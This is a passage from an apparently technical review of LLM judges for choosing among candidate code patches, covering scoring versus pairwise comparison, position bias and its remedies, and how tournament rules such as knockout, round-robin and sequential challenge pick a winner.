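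The four-pool table measures comparison only against an average patch. To test it against scoring, Sunkaraneni and colleagues also ran critics alone on the GPT-5.4 nano pool. Choosing patches by the critics' yes votes worked better than a single attempt, but the gain levelled off well below that of the combined system. Comparison alone did better than critics alone and reached 75.8% with five votes per pair, within a point of the 76.4% that critics and comparisons achieved together. Sunkaraneni and colleagues conclude that yes/no verdicts can remove clearly flawed patches but are too coarse to choose among several plausible ones.

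### When neither format works well

Sunkaraneni and colleagues also measured single verdicts on patches. In these, the critic Qwen3.6-27B accepted nearly every patch, right or wrong, and it did little better when comparing two patches. Given one right and one wrong patch, it declared a tie on 32% of pairs. It chose the right patch in 56% of the remaining pairs.

Out of 100 such pairs, the comparator would get about 38 right, get 30 wrong and tie the other 32. The comparator edge is therefore 0.04, or four percentage points better than tossing a coin.

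The critic can go on the same scale. When a judge can only answer yes or no, its edge on right/wrong pairs is half the difference between two acceptance rates:

critic edge = ½ × (share of right candidates accepted − share of wrong candidates accepted)

For Qwen3.6-27B this is ½ × (0.94 − 0.96), or −0.01, so its verdicts gave no useful information about which patch worked. Pairwise comparison did better, but only slightly better than chance.

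The same calculation gives more mixed results for the study's other tasks. Qwen3-1.7B judged the two sets of mathematics problems, GSM-Plus and MATH, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B judged the contest programs. Acceptance rates are in per cent.

| Task | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Critic edge | Comparator edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, levels 4–5 | 94 | 31 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| GSM-Plus | 96 | 35 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
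| LiveCodeBench | 97 | 56 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| SWE-bench | 94 | 96 | −0.01 | 0.04 |

On contest programs, the critic's edge was slightly larger than the comparator's, but it is probably inflated because the critic's acceptance rates pool candidates from all problems. As with Landesberg's overall correlation, a judge can score well on pooled results just by recognising easy problems. This doesn't help a comparator, which sees two candidates for the same problem. Even so, the table doesn't support the claim that comparison always draws much more information from a judge than a yes/no question does. The task made a much larger difference than the format, although the judges also varied from task to task.

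Patches may be harder to judge than contest programs because whether a patch works often depends on code elsewhere in the project, while a contest program contains everything needed to work out what it does. These judges saw at most 2,000 characters of the issue and 8,000 characters of each patch, and none of the project's other code.

A judge model that can often write a working patch may still be unable to recognise one. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. Suppose a model can write any of 100 patches, exactly one of which is wrong, and writes each equally often no matter which one is wrong. It will produce a working patch 99% of the time, but its output doesn't indicate which patch is wrong. A judge needs further evidence to identify the wrong patch, such as the result of running the code.

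More votes can make up for a small edge in principle. If each vote on a pair is right with probability ½ + σ, and the votes are independent, the chance that most of r votes favour the wrong patch is at most

e^(−2rσ²)

With the edge of 0.40 from the MATH problems, eight votes are enough to push this limit below 10%, but an edge of 0.04 requires 720 votes. But repeated votes by one model are far from independent, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. On the GPT-5.4 nano pool, increasing the votes per pair from three to fifteen left the resolve rate at about 76%.

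A tournament helps somewhat because it spreads its votes over different opponents. Each patch in a pool of eight is compared with the seven others, so small advantages add up. The Qwen3.6-27B comparator achieved 24% of the possible gain with an edge of only 0.04. The four-pool test achieved 46% on patches by the same model, so the judge or its set-up was probably better there.

### Judges trained to score patches

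All the scoring judges so far were general-purpose models following a prompt. Several groups have instead trained models specifically to score patches, and these judges compete much better with comparison. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, built one from Qwen3-30B-A3B. It reads the full record of an agent's work on an issue, including the steps that led to the patch, and answers yes or no to whether the issue is resolved. The score is the probability that the model gives to yes, relative to the two answers together:

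score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The model's score can take any value between 0 and 1, so it can separate two patches that would both receive a plain yes. Shum and colleagues trained the model on agents' past work, labelled by whether the resulting patch passed the tests.

They then had it choose among 32 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified. The resolve rate rose from 51.6% to 62.0% for patches by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, and from 67.0% to 74.6% for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. *SWE-World* (2026) reports a larger gain for a later judge, SWR-32B, which writes out a predicted test report before giving its verdict. With eight attempts per task, SWR-32B raised the resolve rate from 55.0% to 68.2%.

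These gains of 7.6 to 13.2 points are similar to the 5.0 to 13.3 points that Sunkaraneni and colleagues gained with comparison. Scoring one patch at a time can therefore work, provided the judge has been trained to recognize working patches. But the experiments used different patch writers and pool sizes, and the trained judges did not all see the same evidence as the comparators, so the similar gains don't show that the formats are equally good.

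Training a scoring judge doesn't always succeed either. On the Qwen3-Coder-Max attempts, Shum and colleagues found that an earlier trained judge, SWE-Gym's, reached only 65.4%, less than a single attempt without selection. Judges trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes chose worse as the pool grew, because a larger pool is more likely to include a wrong patch with a mistakenly high score, and one such score is enough to decide the choice.

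The result also depended on how much evidence the judge could take in. With a limit of 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), the judge could score only 12.5% of the attempts, and the resolve rate after selection was 67.4%. When the limit was 256,000, it could score all of them, and the rate rose to 74.4%.

Shum and colleagues also report how often a right attempt outscores a wrong one, with ties at half credit. For SWE-RM this was 78% on the Flash attempts and 77% on the Max attempts, or edges of 0.28 and 0.27. These edges are much larger than the comparator's 0.04, but the two attempts in a pair can come from different tasks, so recognising easy tasks raises these figures too.

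The closest thing to a matched test on patches is a pair of separate experiments that both used Qwen3.6-27B with mini-SWE-agent to make eight attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) chose patches with SWE-RM, a trained scorer, and resolved 67.6% of the tasks. Sunkaraneni and colleagues chose patches by comparison and resolved 72.3%, up from an average of 66.4% across their pool. If the two pools were of similar quality, the trained scorer added about one percentage point and comparison added about six.

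SWE-RM was at a disadvantage in that test because the attempts it had to score looked unlike its training examples, which came from older models and a different agent program, OpenHands. Attempts tied for the top score on only 18% of tasks, so saturation was not the main obstacle.

Singh and colleagues compared the two kinds of judge on contest programs, giving both the same training. They trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write and judge programs, one scoring programs singly and the other in pairs. Each copy earned a reward for a score only if it was close to the truth, which was determined by running the programs. Each model then wrote 16 programs per problem and chose one. On LiveCodeBench v5, the model trained on pairs solved 53.9% of problems and the other solved 47.4%. The model trained on pairs also led by 6.8 points on LiveCodeBench v6 and 7.3 points on CodeContests.

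Part of that advantage comes from writing better programs. On CodeContests, the model trained on pairs wrote programs that were already about 6 points better before any selection, which could account for most of the gap there. The difference in program quality was smaller on the other two benchmarks, so more of the lead on those probably reflects better judging. The pairwise judge also made 32 calls in the LiveCodeBench v5 result, compared with 16 for the other judge.

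A trained score can estimate whether a patch works at all, which a comparison can't. This requires good calibration, meaning that about 90% of the attempts with a score near 0.9 should succeed. Shum and colleagues found that SWE-RM's scores differed from the actual success rates by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 22 to 28 points for the SWE-Gym judge. With scores as accurate as SWE-RM's, a developer could set a minimum and reject every patch that fell below it. A judge that is good at choosing the best patch isn't necessarily well calibrated. Two early versions of SWE-RM raised the resolve rate by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, although one had three times the calibration error of the other.

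## How much does the order of presentation change the verdict?

In a pairwise comparison the judge reads one patch before the other, and swapping them can change the verdict. Position bias is a tendency to favour a patch because it comes first or second. A verdict can also change because a language model's output is partly random. To separate the two causes, researchers swap the order and also repeat some prompts exactly. If verdicts change far more often after a swap than on an exact repeat, the order is having an effect, but if the two rates are about the same, the judge is merely inconsistent.

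*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) tested models that judge edited images. One of them, qwen3.5, reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the order was swapped but only 10.5% on exact repeats, so randomness explains few of the reversals after a swap.

When swapping the order changes the verdict, some judges favor one position much more consistently than others. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined comparisons of text summaries in which a judge picked the same position in both orders, and so chose a different summary each time. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second position in 794 of 795 such cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked it in 68 of 106, so many of its changed verdicts could come from inconsistency rather than a preference for that position.

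### What a gap in accuracy reveals

Suppose a judge that can't declare ties compares 100 pairs of patches, one right and one wrong, in both orders. It picks the right patch in 80 pairs when that patch comes first and in 66 when it comes second, so its average accuracy is 73%.

Given those two figures, a rule that requires both orders to agree could be right on anywhere from 46% to 66% of pairs. The rule is right only when the judge is right in both orders, which can happen on at most 66 of the 100 pairs, the number it gets right in the worse order. The minimum is 46 because the judge fails on 20 pairs in one order and 34 in the other, so it fails at least once on no more than 54 pairs.

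If the two verdicts agree on 74 of the 100 pairs, the full breakdown follows:

| The judge's choice in the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Right patch both times | 60 |
| Wrong patch both times | 14 |
| First position both times | 20 |
| Second position both times | 6 |

The 14-point gap in accuracy is the difference between the last two rows, so it measures the judge's lean toward one position but does not count verdict changes that cancel out. A judge that was right 73% of the time in each order would have no gap, but swapping the order could change its verdict on up to 54% of pairs.

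### Order effects on code

Jiang and colleagues tested each pair in CodeJudgeBench in both orders. The general-purpose judges had to write their own answer before choosing a winner. Accuracy shifted by up to 14 points depending on whether the right answer came first or second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1 32B, a model trained to compare answers, favoured the second position on all three tasks. Qwen3-32B was more accurate with the right answer first when it judged new programs, but with the right answer second when it judged repairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate judge, was least affected by the order.

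The effect is largest when the judge has the least information. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) ran the small model Qwen3-4B on the same benchmark. The table gives its percentage accuracy when the right answer came first, then when it came second.

| Task | Easy pairs | Medium pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New programs | 91.2; 91.8 | 70.3; 78.0 | 39.9; 52.1 |
| Repairs | 94.4; 96.2 | 86.0; 86.7 | 43.0; 54.5 |
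| Test cases | 79.2; 88.9 | 64.3; 78.3 | 44.6; 59.2 |

The order of presentation hardly matters on easy programs but changes accuracy by 12 points on hard ones. The judge seems to choose by position when it can't find a difference in the code. These figures are rough. Zhao and colleagues report that their general-purpose Qwen judge gave a usable verdict on only about 44% of inputs, so the results for the two orders may not cover the same pairs.

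The best figure for patches to real projects comes from Sunkaraneni and colleagues, who had every pair judged in both orders. With Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, the verdicts from the two orders agreed 74% of the time. Agreement was 70% on contest programs, and 81% and 85% on the two sets of mathematics problems. They count disagreement between orders as a tie, so some of this judge's 32% tie rate on patches probably comes from changed verdicts rather than from the judge calling the patches equal.

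Access to the project's code raised this judge's accuracy on decided pairs from 56% to 63%, but agreement between its verdicts in the two orders stayed at 74%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues don't report repeated runs of the same comparison in the same order, so the 26% disagreement could come from a preference for one position, inconsistency between runs, or both.

Larger models also change their verdicts on code when the order of the answers is reversed. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges predict which of two code answers a developer had preferred. It used about 500 examples each of code completions, requested edits and chat answers, and presented every pair in both orders. It reports accuracy on the pairs where the verdict held, and an overall accuracy that evidently counts a changed verdict as a miss. Dividing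 the second figure by the first gives the share of verdicts that held. GPT-5 kept its verdict on 86% of completions, 76% of edits and 83% of chat answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so on 82%, 72% and 81%.

The next table gives results for chat answers, in per cent. The last column is calculated from the other two, with half credit for each verdict that changed.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Right when the verdict held | Right, with half credit for changes |
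|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.8 | 65.6 | 63.7 |
| GPT-5 | 82.8 | 62.3 | 60.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.2 | 64.5 | 61.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.6 | 65.2 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.6 | 66.8 | 57.0 |
| Atla Selene 1 Mini | 29.8 | 63.8 | 54.1 |

Llama-3.1-70B appears to be the best judge in the table when only the verdicts that stayed the same after the order was reversed are counted, but it contradicted itself or gave an invalid answer on more than half of the pairs. Accuracy on consistent verdicts makes an unstable judge look better than it is because it excludes the pairs that were difficult for that judge. Counting every changed verdict as wrong makes the judge look worse than it is, and can put one that is merely undecided far below 50%.

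All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may be less affected by order. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that swapping the order changed 32% of verdicts from the small Qwen3-1.7B and still changed 12–15% from several stronger MiniMax models. Across the eight judges tested, the more accurate ones tended to change fewer verdicts (a correlation of −0.96). The test used general instructions, not code.

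### The lean is hard to predict

The evidence suggests that a model's position bias can vary between studies, so it can't be measured once and subtracted. GPT-4o-mini picked the second position in 273 of the 300 order-driven cases in *BayesJudge*, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that it favoured the first position, which won 72% of the time.

A judge's preference for the first or second answer can depend on which model wrote the answers. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) reports how often judges chose the answer shown first on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and chess. The rates ranged from 32% to 68%, and most were below 50%. On one set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-5-mini chose the first answer 35% of the time when GPT-5.2 had written both answers, and 68% when Qwen3-8B had written both. A correction for order bias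 measured on one agent's patches may therefore be wrong for another's.

### When the right program has to win every comparison

An occasional change of verdict matters more when a candidate must win several comparisons. Jiang and colleagues tested this with five programs per contest problem. They paired each correct program with every incorrect one, alternating the correct program's position, and counted a success only if the judge chose the correct program every time.

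AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B were almost equally accurate on single pairs of new programs, at 72.9% and 72.4%. In the best-of-five test, AceReason scored lower than Qwen3, with 29.9% against 37.2% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 61.1% against 65.2% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Jiang and colleagues suggest position bias as the likely cause of the gap.

The example with 100 pairs shows how this could happen. The judge is right on 73% of single comparisons. A perfectly consistent judge with that average would choose the right patch in both orders on 73 pairs, but this one does so on only 60. The 14-point lean alone would account for 7 of the 13 lost pairs, and inconsistency accounts for the other 6. When positions alternate, the judge is certain to fail on any pair it decides by position, because the right program will eventually appear in the position it doesn't favour.

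Position bias doesn't fully explain the results. RM-R1 32B leans to the second position on every task, and its pair accuracy of 65.8% is lower than Qwen3-14B's. It still did better than Qwen3-14B on the Gemini programs, with 39.4%, but much worse on the Claude programs, with 51.0%. How a judge's errors cluster within problems probably matters too.

### What each remedy costs and removes

The simplest procedure uses one fixed order, which is risky if the same candidate always comes first. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) compared 12 chatbots with a fixed baseline in both orders. Coming first raised the win rate by 8.6 percentage points on average, and by 25 points in the most extreme case. The median improvement claimed in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7.0 points, so a fixed order could create a lead as large as a typical published one.

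For the 100 pairs above, the common rules give these results:

| Rule | Calls per pair | Right | Wrong | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right patch always first | 1 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Right patch always second | 1 | 66 | 34 | 0 |
| Random order | 1 | 73 | 27 | 0 |
| Both orders, disagreement broken at random | 2 | 73 | 27 | 0 |
| Both orders, disagreement counts as a tie | 2 | 60 | 14 | 26 |

**Random order** requires no extra judgments. It keeps the judge's position bias from favouring any candidate on average, but the judge can still decide by position. In the 20 pairs where it always picks the first patch, the winner depends only on which patch is randomly placed first.

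More votes don't correct for order bias if they all use the same order. Suppose a judge can't tell two patches apart and picks the first one 60% of the time. A majority of 15 independent votes in that order would pick it 79% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* points out that repeated votes address random changes in the verdict, while a consistent bias toward one position calls for changing the order.

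**Breaking disagreement at random** doubles the number of calls. Guan and Du keep a preference if both orders agree and otherwise pick either answer with equal probability. For a judge that must choose a winner, this has exactly the same chance of success as asking once in a random order. If the two orders agree, either call would have given the same answer, and if they differ, a single call in a random order is equally likely to give either answer. Disagreement between the calls shows that the verdict is uncertain, but picking at random discards that information. Guan and Du's judges may also state no preference, so the equivalence is only approximate for them.

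**Counting disagreement as a tie** shows which pairs need other evidence, such as a test run, a better judge or the results of other comparisons. On the 74 pairs that remain, the judge is right 81% of the time. Overall accuracy does not improve, because half credit for the 26 ties brings the total back to 60 + 13, or 73%. The comparator edge is 0.23 under this rule, random order and random tie-breaking.

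*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* describes keeping only verdicts that agree in both orders as filtering the instability rather than resolving it, and the filter can remove many pairs. A more lenient version also accepts a patch as the winner if the judge picks it in one order and declares a tie in the other. This decides more pairs, but pairs where the judge picks opposite winners in the two orders remain undecided.

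**Averaging both orders** can apply to a judge's accuracy or to its verdicts. Jiang and colleagues average accuracy over the two orders, which measures the judge fairly but doesn't choose a winner for any pair. Averaging verdicts can choose a winner, but if the verdicts are plain choices of A or B, opposite ones average to a tie, the same result as in the last row of the table. The result differs only when the judge also gives margins or probabilities, because a strong preference in one order can then outweigh a weak one in the other.

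Averaging the verdicts from both orders keeps a strong lean toward one position from favouring either patch overall, but the judge still chooses the right patch less often than it would without the lean. A judge with no lean might choose the right patch at odds of 3 to 1, or 75% of the time. If a lean triples the odds of whichever patch comes first, the odds of choosing the right patch become 9 to 1 (90%) when it comes first and even (50%) when it comes second, for an average of 70%. If the lean multiplies the odds by nine instead, the average drops to 61%.

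If the probabilities are available, multiplying the odds from the two orders and taking the square root recovers the original odds: √(9 × 1) = 3. *OSCAR* (2026) tested this kind of adjustment by estimating how strongly judges respond to differences in quality, with and without a separate term for position. Averaging both orders without that term gave an estimate that was 54% of the adjusted value for Llama-4-Scout and 71% for gemma-3n-E4B.

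No way of handling order corrects the verdicts on the 14 pairs where the judge picks the wrong patch in both orders. A verdict that holds in both orders is stable, but it can still be wrong, because a judge that overlooks a fault can overlook it in either position.

### Is order bias a reason to score patches singly?

Single-item scoring avoids position bias because the prompt contains only one patch, but it doesn't necessarily separate right from wrong better. The ten scoring judges in CodeJudgeBench gave tied scores to 49% of pairs on average. In Sunkaraneni and colleagues' tests, swapping the order changed the verdict in 26% of patch comparisons and 30% of contest-program comparisons. The judges and data differ, so the comparison is rough, but both problems leave pairs without a clear winner.

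The results favouring comparison already include the harm done by order bias, since Jiang and colleagues averaged accuracy over both orders and Sunkaraneni and colleagues counted disagreements as ties. An experiment that used one fixed order would be harder to interpret, because its result could depend on the order chosen.

Single scores are not perfectly stable either. *The Coin Flip Judge?* puts the 95% margin of error on one score at ±1.2 points on a 10-point scale, enough to reverse the ranking of two patches with scores of 8 and 9. A judge unaffected by order can also still be inaccurate. In Mittal and colleagues' tests, the small scoring model GRM-Gemma-2B gave the same result in both orders but matched developers' choices on only 60.8% of completions, 45.8% of edits and 53.4% of chat answers.

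A judge may consistently prefer the less broken of two broken patches, so a verdict that holds in both orders doesn't show that the winner is fit to merge.

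## How do tournaments and challenger-against-incumbent rules choose a winner?

Eight patches form 28 pairs, and the judge's verdicts on those pairs can conflict. A tournament rule determines which pairs the judge evaluates and how its verdicts decide the winner.

Suppose a system writes patches A to H for one bug, in that order, and only F works. The judge prefers F to every patch except E, whose fault it misses. Between two broken patches, it prefers the one with the earlier letter, except that it prefers D to A. These verdicts produce different winners under different rules.

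In a knockout, the judge compares patches in pairs, and the loser of each comparison is eliminated. For example, take eight patches, of which only one works. In the first round, A beats B, C beats D, E beats F and G beats H, and one of these verdicts wrongly eliminates the working patch. A then beats C, E beats G, and A beats E in the final, so a patch that doesn't work wins.

In a round-robin, the judge compares every pair of patches. Copeland scoring gives a patch one point for each opponent it beats, and the patch with the most points wins. F wins with six points, while A and B have five each, even though F lost a point to the mistaken verdict in its comparison with E.

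Swiss pairing, which is common in chess tournaments, matches patches with similar records for a fixed number of rounds and eliminates none of them. After three rounds, A is the winner because it has won all its matches, while F lost to E and won its other two.

In a sequential challenge, the first patch starts as the incumbent, and each later patch must beat the current incumbent to replace it. Suppose patches A to H arrive in alphabetical order. A holds off B and C. D replaces A and holds off E, then F replaces D and holds off G and H. F wins because it never meets E. If F had arrived just before E, E would have replaced it and won.

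| Rule | Comparisons, 8 patches | Comparisons, 16 patches | Successive rounds, 8 patches | Winner here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 15 | 3 | A |
| Sequential challenge | 7 | 15 | 7 | F |
| Swiss | 12 | 32 | 3 | A |
| Round-robin | 28 | 120 | 1 | F |

Showing each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls, and repeating votes increases it further. A round-robin needs the most calls but can run them all at once, whereas each match in a sequential challenge must wait for the previous one. All four rules produce a winner even if all eight patches are broken.

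Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that Copeland scoring always picks a working patch if the judge prefers every working patch to every broken one. Suppose there are three working patches and five broken ones. Each working patch beats all five broken ones, so it has at least five points. A broken patch can beat only the other four broken ones, so it has at most four. The judge's verdicts between two working patches, or between two broken ones, don't affect this result.

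When the judge makes occasional mistakes, a round-robin has a theoretical advantage over a knockout that grows with the size of the pool. *ExPairT-LLM* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2026) analyses a pool with one correct candidate and at least 25 wrong ones. If the judge picks the correct candidate in 90% of its matches, chooses at random between wrong ones and makes independent errors, a round-robin with Copeland scoring finds the correct candidate at least 89% of the time. In a knockout of 26, the correct candidate would have to win four or five matches in a row, which would happen about 60% of the time.

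Small details of a rule can also favour some candidates. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), the judge votes four times in each knockout match. The first candidate advances only if it wins more than half the votes, so a 2–2 split sends the second candidate through. If the judge voted at random, the second candidate would advance 69% of the time.

### How V1 chooses its pairs

The method of Singh and colleagues is a form of Swiss pairing that tries to use its comparisons where the ranking is least certain. The judge scores both patches in a pair from 1 to 10, so each comparison has a margin as well as a winner. Every patch starts with a rating of 0.5, which the algorithm then replaces with a weighted win rate:

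rating = Σ(w × v) / Σw

The sums cover all the patch's comparisons so far. The result v is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. The weight w is the difference between the two scores divided by 9, with a minimum of 0.1.

Suppose a patch wins one comparison 9–4, loses another 6–7 and ties a third 8–8. The weights are 0.56, 0.11 and 0.10, so the large win counts about five times as much as the narrow loss. With the tie counted as half a win, the patch's rating is (0.56 + 0.05) / 0.77, or 0.79. Without weights, its win rate would be 0.50.

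In the first of its two phases, the algorithm compares every patch with at least two others. It starts with random pairs, then takes the patches with the fewest comparisons and pairs each with the closest-rated patch it has not yet been compared with.

In the second phase, the algorithm sorts the patches by rating and matches each in turn with the closest-rated patch among the next eight places. It repeats this until it reaches its comparison limit. Close matches are the most informative under the Bradley-Terry model because their results are the hardest to predict. The algorithm prefers a new pair to a repeat only if the rating gaps are equal, so the same two patches can be compared again.

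Singh and colleagues compared this scheme with random pairing on the 131 problems of LiveCodeBench v6, using GPT-OSS-20B and the same number of comparisons. The scheme solved 76.3% of problems and random pairing solved 72.5%, a difference of five problems. The scheme skips a larger share of a round-robin's comparisons for contest programs than for patches. They used at most three comparisons per candidate, which is 48 of the 120 possible pairs for 16 programs but 24 of the 28 for eight patches.

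Weighting by margin helps only if the judge's margins reflect how likely it is to be right. Suppose the judge in the earlier example preferred F to six patches by one point each, but preferred E to F by six points. F would win six of its seven matches but have a rating of only 0.5. A confident mistake therefore does more harm under margin weighting than under Copeland scoring, where it lowers the score by one point.

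### How much does the rule matter?

Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested four rules on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, giving each rule the same eight GPT-5.4 nano patches per task. GPT-5.4 nano also judged the patches, voting five times on each pair. "Sequential king" apparently runs challenges in sequence, and "strict dominance" presumably looks for a patch that beats all the others.

| Rule | Tasks resolved | Resolve rate (%) | Oracle-gap recovery (%) |
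|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland round-robin | 379 | 75.8 | 73.3 |
| Strict dominance | 379 | 75.8 | 73.3 |
| Sequential king | 378 | 75.6 | 71.7 |
| Knockout | 373 | 74.6 | 63.3 |

Only the knockout falls behind the other methods, by six tasks. Some of that gap is probably chance, because a knockout with three votes per match did better in another analysis of the same pool, resolving 75.2% of tasks. That knockout averaged 20 judge calls per task. A round-robin with one vote per pair used 26 calls and resolved 75.5%. With three votes per pair, it used 78 calls and resolved 76.2%, so on this pool the 58 extra calls gained one percentage point over the knockout.

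Cutting the pool to a shortlist before the tournament lowered the resolve rate more than using a rule with fewer calls on all eight patches. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues compared only a shortlist of three patches, with three votes per pair, the resolve rate was 72.5%. With a shortlist of four, it was 73.9%, but this took 17 calls, only three fewer than the knockout needed for all eight patches.

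Several ways of counting round-robin results, including forcing a winner and weighting votes by the judge's confidence, produced results that differed by at most one percentage point on the pools written by Qwen models. Giving the judge access to the project's code made a larger difference. On a fixed pool of Qwen3.6-27B patches, it raised the share of tasks resolved by the judge's choices from 67.0% to 69.6% and oracle-gap recovery from 24% to 40%.

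The rule mattered more in a test by Guan and Du, where the task was to complete the last move of a chess game legally. GPT-5.2 wrote eight answers to each of 300 problems, and GPT-5-mini judged them in pairs. The knockout picked a correct answer on 70.0% of problems, Swiss pairing on 70.3%, and double elimination, in which a candidate drops out after two losses, on 72.3%. A Copeland round-robin did so on 75.7%, or 17 more problems than the knockout. No rule could have exceeded 80%, because the other problems had no correct answer among the eight.

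Guan and Du repeated the knockout with five random brackets, and the share solved ranged only from 68.7% to 71.3%, so an unlucky draw does not explain its result. They still conclude that the choice of tournament rule barely matters, because all the tournaments beat their methods that don't use comparisons, and the knockout needs a quarter of the matches.

The two experiments' results may differ because the chess pools contained more wrong answers, which gave a knockout more chances to choose one. On problems with at least one correct answer, about 2.3 of the eight chess answers were wrong on average, compared with about 1.1 of the eight GPT-5.4 nano patches.

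### When a newcomer must beat the incumbent

Sequential challenge suits contributions that arrive over time. A project may already have a patch for a bug when someone submits another, or an agent may revise its own work for many rounds. The incumbent usually stays if there is a tie, because replacing it takes work and the judge did not rate the challenger higher.

This rule offers less protection than it seems to if the judge is weak. With access to the project's code, the Qwen3.6-27B judge of Sunkaraneni and colleagues tied 33% of pairs of one right and one wrong patch, and was right on 63% of the rest. When a broken patch challenges a working incumbent, it wins with probability

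0.67 × 0.37 = 0.25

If errors are independent, a working incumbent survives four such challenges with probability 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. A working challenger replaces a broken incumbent with probability 0.67 × 0.63, or 0.42.

The judge can vote several times, and the rule can require the challenger to lead by more than one vote. The lead is the challenger's votes minus the incumbent's, ignoring ties. The table shows the effect, in per cent, if the votes are independent and all have the same probabilities.

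| Votes | Lead required | Broken challenger replaces working incumbent | Working incumbent survives four broken challengers | Working challenger replaces broken incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25 | 32 | 42 |
| 5 | 1 | 22 | 36 | 59 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 67 | 37 |
| 15 | 1 | 16 | 50 | 75 |
| 15 | 3 | 5 | 81 | 52 |

Adding votes without requiring a larger lead helps working challengers more than it protects working incumbents. With a single vote, a third of comparisons tie and leave the incumbent in place. Ties are less common with five votes, so the incumbent loses some of that protection. Requiring a larger lead restores it, but more working challengers then fail to replace the incumbent.

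These figures are too optimistic about repeated votes, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes.

Arrival order also matters a lot. Suppose only one of eight patches works, and the judge votes once per comparison. If the working patch arrives last, it has to win only one comparison and is chosen 42% of the time. If it arrives first, it must defeat seven challengers and is chosen 14% of the time. Arriving second is worst, at 8%, because the patch must replace the incumbent and then defeat six challengers.

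Averaged over all arrival orders, the working patch wins 20% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. A knockout that breaks ties at random also gives 20%. In a round-robin, the working patch would win about 3.0 of its seven matches on average and each broken patch about 2.3, if broken patches tie with each other equally often. But with seven broken patches, at least one would often finish ahead by chance.

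In the test on GPT-5.4 nano patches, by contrast, the sequential rule resolved only one task fewer than the Copeland round-robin, probably mainly because most of the patches worked. On tasks with any working patch, nearly seven of the eight worked on average, so a working incumbent rarely faced four broken challengers. If a broken challenger did win, another working patch often replaced it later.

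If each patch has an 87% chance of working, even the weak judge, voting once per comparison, would end a sequential challenge with a working patch about 92% of the time. In the actual test, the sequential rule chose a working patch on 378 of the 395 tasks that had one, or 96%. GPT-5.4 nano also voted five times per pair and may have been a better judge of these patches than Qwen3.6-27B was of its own.

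### Loops that keep or discard changes

An agent that keeps revising its work can face far more than seven challengers. If the chance that a new challenger works stays constant, the chance that the incumbent works settles at a fixed level:

odds that the incumbent works = odds that a challenger works × (working challenger's success rate / broken challenger's success rate)

With one vote, a working challenger has a 0.42 chance of replacing a broken incumbent, and a broken challenger has a 0.25 chance of replacing a working one, a ratio of 1.7. If one challenger in ten works, the incumbent will work only 16% of the time in the long run, however many rounds the agent completes. With fifteen independent votes and a required lead of three, it would work 53% of the time.

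With one vote per comparison, the tie rate does not affect that long-run level. Ties reduce both success rates by the same proportion, so they make replacements less frequent but no more accurate. Requiring a lead does make replacements more accurate. It is more useful in a long loop than in a pool of eight, because a loop will probably produce another working challenger if the rule rejects one, while a pool may contain only one.

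Storing earlier versions would let the agent return to a working patch after a bad replacement. The agent could also save its best candidates for a final round-robin, so that one mistaken verdict doesn't decide the winner.

Some loops avoid the judge's errors by measuring each candidate directly. Singh and colleagues note that AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, depends on external evaluators to guide its search. They used mathematics problems from the 2025 AIME competition to test whether a model's own comparisons could play a similar role.

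The loop starts with 16 solutions. In each round, the model reads the solutions in groups of four and combines each group into a new solution. After every two rounds, it compares the solutions in pairs and keeps only the top eight for later groups. Accuracy reached 90% early and settled at 93.3%. Without selection, the loop took longer to reach a similar result, and choosing the eight by single-item scores was slower still.

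When the same kind of loop ran on contest programs without selection, the share of problems with at least one correct program in the pool fell over the rounds, so combining programs sometimes lost a correct one. Singh and colleagues did not test selection within the loop on code, so it is unclear whether comparisons would have kept those programs.

### Preferences that go in circles

A judge may prefer patch A to B, B to C and C to A. With such non-transitive preferences, the last of the three patches to arrive always wins a sequential challenge. For example, if A and B come first, A beats B and then loses to C.

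If a judge prefers patch A to B, B to C, and C to A, a round-robin reveals the cycle because each patch has one win, but it then needs another way to break the tie. Comparing every candidate with one fixed baseline can hide the cycle. With B as the baseline, A looks better than C because A beats B and C does not, even though the judge prefers C to A in a direct comparison.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often judges' preferences among chatbot answers are non-transitive. They took instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that includes some coding problems, and had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare answers from sets of three chatbots. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged each judge's preferences across the two.

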